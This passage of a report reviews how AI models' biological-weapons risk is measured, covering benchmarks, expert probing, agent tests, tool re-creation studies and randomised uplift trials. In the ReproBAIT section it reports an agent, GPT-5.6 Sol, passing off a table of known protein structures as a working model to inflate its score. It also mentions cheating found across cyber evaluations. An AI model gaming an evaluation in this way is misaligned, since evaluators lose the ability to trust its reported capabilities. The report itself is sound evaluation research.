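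Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk, but this conclusion depends heavily on how they combined the ratings. About 10% of the answers scored at least 6 on all three of hazard, accuracy and completeness. The share rose to 48% when answers needed at least 6 either for hazard or for both accuracy and completeness. The first rule could miss an accurate and complete answer whose danger the raters underestimated, but the second counts many answers that the raters thought fairly safe. The team used both rules and a third, weighted score, then averaged the grades.

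The benchmark also has no expert baseline. Its designers kept only prompts that ordinary web searches could not easily answer, and treated a good answer as evidence of at least some uplift. Comparing a model with web search is more relevant to misuse than comparing it with professors, since an attacker's alternative is usually a search engine. But the designers ran no uplift study, so they inferred the uplift from their own searches.

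### When a test stops being informative

A score above the expert baseline shows that the model's written answers to those questions were better than the average expert's under the test conditions. This gives a government reason to stop assuming that an attacker would need to recruit an expert for advice. It is not evidence that the model could replace the expert in a laboratory, where problems are not presented as clearly worded questions.

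Once every new model beats the experts on a test, comparing models with people gives the same result each time. The test can still show which models are better until it becomes saturated, meaning that the top models all score too high to be distinguished. New models now beat the experts on the VCT, but the test is not clearly saturated, since GPT-5.5 outscored every expert while still getting almost half of the questions wrong.

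Psychologists who design school examinations have a theory of why this happens, called item response theory, and AI researchers have adopted it. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, does not help to rank them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that a question is most informative when a model has about an even chance of answering it correctly. In the standard version of the theory, the information a question provides is

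a² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of a correct answer and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. At p = 0.5, the last two terms multiply to 0.25. At p = 0.95 they come to less than 0.05, so the question provides about a fifth as much information. At p = 0.99 it provides about a twenty-fifth.

Scores can also level off well below 100%. SecureBio has a sister test on laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying. Reflection AI found that the top five of its 13 models scored between 60% and 61% on it, about twice the expert score of 31%. The models may all lack the same knowledge, or specialists might dispute the answers to some of the questions the models miss. If disputed answers are the cause, better models will not score much higher, and the flat scores could be mistaken for a pause in progress.

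Changing a test's format may not keep it useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and number of questions, and that format had no strong effect. Harder questions help for a time. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could be expected to answer. PhD-level biologists averaged below 14% on it, but a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%.

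Evaluators can also test models on unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built on 21 private experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. It can't have read the answers in training, but 21 results are too few to measure small differences between models.

An average score can hide progress on the questions that matter most. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, applied item response theory to biology benchmarks and found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a harder group still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risk. Testers may therefore miss a sign of increased risk unless they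 look at results on the hard questions separately.

### Epoch AI's criticism, and the case for keeping the tests

The most detailed public critique of how developers use these benchmarks is *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI. It reviewed what eight AI companies had published about testing their models for biological risk. Four had apparently published nothing. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

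The most common public benchmarks were the VCT, parts of a general biology test called LAB-Bench, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Ho and Berg considered the VCT by far the most informative. One part of LAB-Bench asks a model to find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, perhaps because its makers intended it mainly for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. By June 2025, LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated.

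Ho and Berg also objected that companies described their other evaluations too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic, for example, had set a threshold of five times the score that people achieved with the internet alone. That score was 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and the company did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%. Some secrecy about weapons is sensible, but disclosing the range of a scoring scale would pose little danger. Companies also have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result could delay a release. Ho and Berg therefore suggested giving more weight to outside testers such as AISI and CAISI.

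Their third objection was that the tests miss what sceptics consider the main obstacles, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They thought sceptics might overstate the need for hands-on skill, and noted that many people already have laboratory access. They concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But because the results did not rule out that danger, they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision that May to apply stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model.

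Question tests are quicker and cheaper to run than experiments with people. AISI calls its own experiments with human participants "slow, expensive, and not easy to deploy at scale", and uses automated question tests to keep up with new models even though the results can be hard to interpret. Reflection AI ran four biology question tests three times on each of 13 models, collecting nearly 20,000 answers. No laboratory trial could compare that many models. Ho and Berg themselves accept that only benchmarks make it easy to compare scores across companies and over time.

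A model that cannot answer questions about a subject is unlikely to be much help to someone attempting it, whatever the other obstacles are. Testers can therefore use question tests as a first filter, clearing weak models cheaply and saving expert time for strong ones. This works only if the testers got the model's best performance and the model was not refusing to answer. It doesn't work for biological AI tools, many of which can't answer written questions.

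When the question is whether a model knows enough biology to be useful to an attacker, a very low test score is better evidence than a very high one. Others describe the opposite asymmetry. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger is right that no test covers every way a model might cause harm, but whether a model knows enough biology is a narrower question.

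The filter has become less useful at the frontier, where hardly any model scores low. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes with weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out its next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Developers of weaker models can still make the more limited argument that releasing them would add little to what attackers can already download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that an open model for programming scored roughly level with the experts on the VCT, but no higher than other open models. That finding supports the limited argument, though it does not show that the models already available are harmless.

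## Expert probing and tests of AI agents on biological tasks

Short questions can show what a model knows, but not whether it could plan a whole experiment or do the computer work for one without help. Evaluators test this with two slower methods. In expert probing, specialists hold long conversations with a model or grade detailed plans that it writes. In agent tests, the model works through a task over many steps, using web search, programming tools and sometimes biological AI tools.

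AISI, a government body, uses both expert probing and agent tests, but much of the published evidence comes from outside government. Governments use work by two outside groups, SecureBio and RAND. SecureBio briefed CAISI staff working on biology standards in 2025 and co-wrote an agent study with AISI in 2026. RAND paid for its own agent study from its income and philanthropic donations, and ran it on Inspect, testing software that AISI makes freely available.

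### Long conversations with a model

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Alongside its question tests, three of its staff spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models. All three had PhDs, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. The conversations were meant to test the models' knowledge of dual-use topics and how readily the models shared it.

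The model's scientific reasoning impressed the experts. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. The study was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen it in training. But the same version misread a published paper and repeated the mistake until an expert pointed it out. A novice might never have noticed the mistake, and a test made of separate questions would probably have missed it too, since it gives a model no chance to defend a wrong answer.

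On risky subjects, the models usually gave general guidance but withheld practical detail. SecureBio concluded that this probably limits how much they help novices, while experienced people might still benefit from advice on where to direct their research. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. In two of the experts' specialities, the models also refused so much that it was hard to judge how much they knew.

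Three people can cover only part of biology, and another three might have asked different questions and formed a different impression. The method also produces a description instead of a score, which makes it hard to track progress between models. SecureBio's experts did compare the new versions with GPT-5.4, but the models had different safeguards, so the experts could not easily tell whether differences in the answers came from the models' knowledge or from those safeguards.

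### How AISI grades a long plan

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a more standardised method that AISI developed in 2024. The model gets a general goal and has to write step-by-step instructions for achieving it. A good answer is about ten times as long as the answer to an ordinary test question, and AISI expects a perfect one would take a human expert several hours.

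Another language model grades the plan from 0 to 10, using an expert-written rubric. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. The grader works upwards and stops at the first level the plan fails to meet. AISI calls a plan "feasible" if it scores at least 5. A plan that scores lower lacks something essential and would not work without correction.

This rule scores a plan by its weakest part, which makes sense for an experiment but can hide how much plans differ. Two plans might both score 2 because they omit the same component, even if one would otherwise have scored 3 and the other 8. AISI therefore also calculates a score that gives partial credit for everything the plan gets right. The grader marks each plan ten times and AISI reports the median, so one unusual mark has little effect.

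Repeating the grading doesn't correct the results if the grader is consistently too generous. AISI checked for this on a harmless task, writing instructions for genetically modifying a petunia. The automated grader rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then reviewed a small sample of the plans that had passed and lowered the grades of more than 70% of them.

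Much of the disagreement came from one line of the rubric, which required the plan to name a particular component. The grader often accepted a generic description, and the experts did not. The experts were following the rubric closely, so their lower grades don't necessarily mean they thought the plans would fail. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component makes success more likely.

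They also report that the automated grades correlated strongly with experts' grades after several rounds of revision. Both findings can be true, because a grader that adds two points to the expert's score for every plan will rank the plans exactly as the expert would but pass many more of them at the threshold of 5. The method is therefore better for comparing the plans of two models than for estimating how many of a model's plans would work.

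The rubrics have other weaknesses. A plan that uses a valid approach the rubric doesn't cover gets a low score, and the grader occasionally gives credit for information that isn't in the plan. Only a few experts helped set the threshold. There was also no expert baseline, so a score of 6 could be better or worse than a typical specialist's. Little of the work of refining one rubric carries over to the next task.

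AISI later used long-form tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models first wrote feasible plans for three dual-use tasks in late 2024. AISI checked some of these plans in a wet lab and confirmed that they could work, which is much stronger evidence than a grade from another model.

### From writing plans to doing the work

The *Trends Report* also covers a test in which AI agents designed plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The design work takes place entirely on a computer. An agent has to identify the right DNA sequences, retrieve them from online databases, put them together and produce a correctly formatted file.

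By late 2025, models could find and retrieve the sequences without being told which ones they needed or where to look. They still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless thought AI help might cut this work from weeks to days. It does not appear to have published a newer result on the task, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

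An agent can be good at every step of a task and still usually fail to finish it. If it completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete all ten only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. Modest improvements in reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. In practice, the steps are rarely independent, since an agent may fix an early mistake or compound it.

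SecureBio's ABC-Bench tests agents on practical tasks involved in assembling DNA and compares them with PhD biologists who have at least two years of coding experience. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that required biological creativity. Because ABC-Bench tests each task separately, good scores on all of them do not show that an agent could carry out the whole sequence.

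### RAND's test of seven agents

Biological AI tools often lack a simple interface, and users must know which tool to choose, how to prepare the data and what to do when the program fails. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that agents could take over much of this work and recommends testing agents and tools together.

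In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested, for RAND, seven models released between February and April 2026. They first tested whether agents could choose a suitable tool. Of their 61 questions, 32 asked for a tool that performs a certain function, while 29 described a design goal that carried some risk. They posed each question both with and without a list of 53 tools to choose from, and every agent attempted all the questions three times.

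Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions when they had the list, where guessing would have scored very low. All of them did worse on the questions about design goals, including those that rarely refused. Lee and colleagues caution that these questions may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that models are bad at applying what they know about the tools.

The second part tested whether agents could operate two tools that an earlier risk index had marked as high priority. One makes predictions about viral proteins and the other designs new proteins. Many of the agents that attempted the first task succeeded often, but few did so every time. Their failures often resulted from a single error in calculation or data handling. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues think a person checking the agents' work might have caught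 many of these errors. If so, testing agents alone understates what an agent and its user could do together.

The strongest models are largely missing from these results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused most attempts with the first tool, or their developers' filters blocked those attempts. RAND used the versions that paying customers get, so its results reflect both ability and safeguards. AISI can avoid this problem when a developer gives it a version without safeguards.

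### GPT-5.5 on questions and on agent tasks

SecureBio ran into a similar problem even though it tested GPT-5.5 with the developer's biological content filters switched off. Those filters are separate from the model and screen its inputs and outputs. The model still refused some requests, as it had learned to do in training.

The model refused at most 5% of the questions on each of SecureBio's four question tests, so refusals hardly affected its scores. It outscored the human experts on all four. The agent tests were less conclusive. On each of ABC-Bench's three tasks, the model beat the median expert and did at least as well as GPT-5.4, but it did not set the highest score on any. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple programming errors. It also fully or partly refused 23% of the attempts at one task.

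The model refused even more often on SecureBio's other agent test, ABLE, whose nine tasks follow the stages of designing a protein with biological AI tools. After correcting for refusals, SecureBio found that the model performed about as well as other leading models, but too few attempts remained to conclude much.

How testers count refusals can greatly change an agent's score. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, refuses six, and succeeds in three of the other four. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. The lower score is closer to what an ordinary user would experience, while the higher one is closer to what the model can do. But even the higher score could mislead, because the requests a model accepts may be easier than those it refuses. GPT-5.5's weaker results on agent tasks may therefore reflect the difficulty of measuring its ability as much as the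 ability itself.

### Rebuilding biological AI tools

Some developers of biological AI tools keep their code and trained models private, either for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. Others want to control who can use a tool. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes restricting riskier tools more tightly while keeping access fair for legitimate researchers. These restrictions would be less effective if anyone could ask an AI agent to build a copy of the tool.

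*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI and SecureBio, tested whether four coding agents could re-create selected functions of three published tools. Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. It received training data and either the full paper about the tool or only the abstract. The researchers then scored each copy as a percentage of the original tool's performance on one main measure.

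| Tool | Average scores, by agent and by information given | Did any agent clearly re-create the function? |
|---|---|---|
| Least complex | 99% to 102% | Yes |
| Intermediate | 68% to 110% | Yes |
| Most complex | 0% to 101% | No |

An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents were optimising for one measure, which the original developers had less reason to do. The scores of about 100% for the most complex tool are more misleading. They all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made a table of known protein structures and returned entries from it instead of building a working model. The researchers discovered this because they also compared the outputs with known structures. Cheating is a general hazard of automatic scoring, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

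The failures on the most complex tool are also hard to interpret. The original developers' own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same limits, so the agents may have failed more from a lack of computing time than from a lack of skill.

An average attempt to copy a tool cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Having the full paper raised the average score on the intermediate tool from 84.5% to 92.2% and made no clear difference on the other two. This suggests that a developer would gain little protection by publishing only a summary, but the agents may already have seen the papers or the code in training. An automated check found signs of recall in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on the intermediate tool. A tool that is absent from the models' training data might be harder to copy.

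Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code is not enough to control access to a tool's capabilities. They tested only three tools. None of the agents had to find its own data, so restricting the most sensitive data might still work where withholding code does not, and the researchers call for more work on such restrictions. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI separately found that removing hazardous data before training an open-weight tool was effective, but it warns that the effect may not survive further training.

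AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says the team shares its findings with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The results are a reason for these groups not to assume a tool is contained just because its developer has kept the code private.

### Small samples, high costs and sensitive settings

Agent tests produce far fewer data points than question tests. RAND gave its agents ten attempts at each version of an operating task. If an agent succeeds in seven of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%. More attempts would narrow that range but would not show how well the agent would do with a different tool.

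Running more tasks takes a lot of time and expert work. Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI for research, tested 13 models on 20 harmless tasks in computational biology. The best model averaged 0.48 out of 1. An attempt took 6.8 hours on average, so one attempt by each model at each task takes nearly 1,800 hours of running time, although testers can run many attempts at once. Experts also have to design each task and work out how to mark it.

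Results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. In a side experiment, Muthupandiyan and colleagues switched three models to different software. Two scored almost the same, but the third, Kimi K3, fell from 72% to zero when it had the full paper, probably because it could not call its tools properly. They made only one attempt in each setting, but a tester who had used only the new software might have concluded that the model had no ability. AISI has also found that agents' measured capability changes when testers allow them more computing power. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get a model's best performance, and without it a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

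### The gap between a computer result and a physical one

None of these agent tests involved making anything in a laboratory. RAND checked whether agents ran the protein-design tool correctly, but not whether the resulting proteins would function. In the re-creation study, the main measure for the least complex tool was whether the molecules it proposed were chemically valid, which does not show what they would do in a living thing. A digital design may need many rounds of filtering and laboratory testing before anyone knows whether it works.

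Written plans have a similar limit. Pencharz and colleagues point out that text-based tasks leave out trial and error, and that fixing a failed experiment is likely to be a major obstacle. Bad advice can add to the difficulty. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed a laboratory trial and found that models from mid-2025 frequently gave novices incorrect advice.

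AISI's wet-lab checks show that the instructions in the few plans it selected can work, but not that a beginner could follow them.

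## Trials that measure whether AI helps people

To find out whether beginners can follow a model's advice, researchers have to watch them try. In a randomised uplift study, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone (the control group). Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more able than the other, so a large enough difference in success is probably due to the AI.

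### AISI's trials

AISI has reported two results from its own government-funded studies with non-experts. In one, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a dual-use task in virology. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2.8 to 7.9. The whole range is far above 1, the value that would mean no effect, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

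The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. How much AI raised the success rate therefore depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 20% of that group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.2, which is a success rate of 54%, so AI would have made success 2.7 times as likely. If only 2% had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 9%, more than four times as high. AISI's summary of the study includes the odds ratio but not the two success rates, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

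The other result comes from the laboratory. AISI wrote that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence of uplift because AISI's summary doesn't include the number of novices or a comparison group's results. The link between use and success doesn't prove that the model helped either, since persistent people may both ask more questions and repeat failed experiments more often. AISI has said it aims to publish more of this work.

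### A pilot study at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the US Energy Department funds, ran a small trial described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues. Ten of the laboratory's employees, none with wet-lab experience, spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, and the other five had only the internet. The laboratory published the counts for both groups.

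On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If the same four of the ten would have finished with or without AI, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the counts don't show how many in either group would have finished without that help.

The team's observations may be more useful than its counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, but its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but volunteers said its long answers slowed them down.

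Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on describing how AI helps people, because participants vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense. A developer could use such descriptions to see where safeguards would do the most good. A government that wanted to know how many more people would succeed with AI would still need a larger trial.

### The largest laboratory trial

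*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants, the largest public trial of its kind when it was published. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. The funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

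Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The 77 people in the AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

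The participants worked on five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks did not form a usable whole. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

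| Outcome | Success rate with AI, as a multiple of the rate without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring out liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 69% with AI and 55% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable, partly because the people who dropped out of one group may have differed from those who dropped out of the other. The researchers also tested several outcomes without adjusting for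 the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

AI did seem to help people get further, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry over. Using a statistical model that allowed for this, they estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

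In the transcripts, the models gave participants usable step-by-step guidance on growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. This may explain why the benefit was limited, since a novice would struggle to notice such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which conflicts with what AISI observed in its own laboratory studies.

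### What nine successes can show

The trial's main result depends on only nine people who succeeded, 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, as if AI had cut the chance of success by about a fifth. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the group's rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18, which would look like a benefit.

The confidence interval measures this fragility. A common textbook method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

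√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

The natural logarithm of 0.79 is about −0.24. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −1.51 to 1.04, and converting back from logarithms gives 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better with small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which are based on the numbers of people who finished. The total number of participants matters mainly because it affects how many people finish. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the textbook interval would have narrowed to between about 0.53 and 1.18.

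If the internet group's true success rate was 6.6%, the published interval is compatible with a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to 17%. AI could therefore have done anything from seriously hindering novices to more than doubling the number who succeed. The result of "no significant difference" leaves all these possibilities open and does not show that AI had no effect.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to complete the core tasks. They planned for 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect if it was real, on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters, whom they surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised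 the success rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers state what an uplift study does and does not have the power to show. A reader who sees only "no significant uplift" can't tell whether the trial ruled out a large effect or was too small to detect one.

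Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial and assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the result is weaker evidence than a planned test would provide. It is still the best available estimate for novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory, and it suggests that AI helps them modestly and is very unlikely to triple their chance of success.

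### Trials at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects on work done entirely at a computer. Researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI ran the study with colleagues from two universities. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4. The control group could search the internet but not use AI.

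Access to AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which is above the expert average. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio like AISI's. The ratio of the two average accuracy rates is about 3.5.

The study was not fully randomised. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI from task to task, while 47 others, who had a science background and could program, each worked in one condition. Alternating is a sensible way to allow for differences in ability, but much of the evidence then comes from only ten people. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave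 them little reason to cheat, but it may also have given them little reason to persist with a long internet search, which would widen the gap between the groups.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If having the paper explains the result, much of AI's value to a novice may lie in finding the right source.

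Models working alone often did better than novices working with models. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Good advice was available from the models, but participants did not always obtain it or follow it. They had little trouble with refusals, as about 90% of those with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

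Studies of whole attack plans have found less uplift in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes a large pre-release study of a model in which non-experts wrote attack plans. One group used a search engine, another used the model, and a third drafted a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts marked the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with the model sometimes received expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon had a commercial interest in the results because it used them to decide on safeguards and release.

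This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result. AISI's participants had to write workable instructions for one laboratory task, while the participants in Amazon's study also had to plan how to obtain materials, deliver a weapon and avoid detection. A model that is very good at biology may help little with those other steps. The same paper describes an earlier RAND study that assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without the models available in summer 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, but a study of that size could have detected only a very large difference.

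### Why plans and laboratory results can disagree

AISI's protocol study and the trial by Zhang and colleagues both found odds ratios above four, while the Active Site trial found no significant effect. These results can all be correct, because a laboratory trial can miss an improvement that a planning trial would easily detect. For example, if AI raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 20% to 54%, but only one in ten people with a workable plan has the skill to carry it out, the share who finish rises from 2% to 5.4%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that would be one or two people in the internet group and about four in the AI group. The trial would probably not detect this difference, even though AI multiplied the share who finish by the same amount as the share with a workable plan.

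The effect may also be smaller in the laboratory than on written tasks. A novice can submit a model-written plan without understanding it, but has to do the laboratory work in person. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from their AI group often seemed to contain model-written text. A trial that lasts eight weeks also gives the internet group time to catch up. In the Active Site trial, the AI group made its first requests for DNA-assembly materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. With more time, the AI group's early progress might have led to more finished tasks, or the internet group might have caught up.

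Planning trials are therefore more informative about people who have laboratory skill but no plan, and laboratory trials about people who have neither. A government that worries mainly about complete beginners should give the laboratory results more weight.

### Recurring problems

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology and other fields. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial. The interviewees discussed 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. Most interviewees had recruited whoever was easiest to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

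Nobody can recruit real attackers, so researchers have to decide which volunteers resemble them. Students who answer an advertisement in Boston may learn faster than a typical extremist, but they have less reason to persist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect participants' performance. Stronger motivation would probably raise success in both groups, so it is hard to predict whether measured uplift would rise or fall.

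The tasks have to be harmless, which limits how closely they can resemble the dangerous work they stand in for. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that a good stand-in should be hard enough that almost nobody in the control group can finish it, because otherwise AI has little room to help. They judged their own task too easy by this standard. A task can also be so hard that almost nobody finishes it even with AI, as the Active Site trial shows. That trial also gave participants a stocked laboratory, so it did not test whether AI would help someone set one up or obtain supplies.

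Keeping AI away from the control group is also getting harder. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and participants can use a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI tools during sessions and banned participants from studying outside them. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional AI use, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Strict blocking makes the comparison cleaner, but it compares AI with an AI-free internet that fewer and fewer people use.

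Paskov and colleagues considered only one of their nine groups of problems specific to language models: the model can change during the study. In Active Site's trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. Researchers can avoid this by using one version of a model throughout, which gives a precise measurement, but of a model that is older by the time the trial ends. Adding new models keeps a trial more current but makes it less clear what the trial measured.

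Trial results take time to publish. Active Site's results appeared six months after its last session, and the Los Alamos team published its results for o1 about a year after that model came out. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and many people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models with high scores on biology questions did not produce large gains for novices in the laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence about what novices could do with current models.

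### The missing trials with trained scientists

Almost all of these participants were novices. The few trials with trained biologists have mostly tested written work. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students, and found small gains that were not statistically significant. Anthropic has since reported larger gains in its own planning trials with PhD-level biologists, although even the best plans had serious flaws. No public trial appears to have compared trained scientists' laboratory work with and without AI.

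Results from novices are a poor guide to what a trial with trained scientists would find, since Chan and colleagues suggest that the size of the uplift may depend on the user's expertise. Other researchers have demonstrated AI systems working productively with trained scientists, but without control groups, these demonstrations don't show how much the AI contributed.

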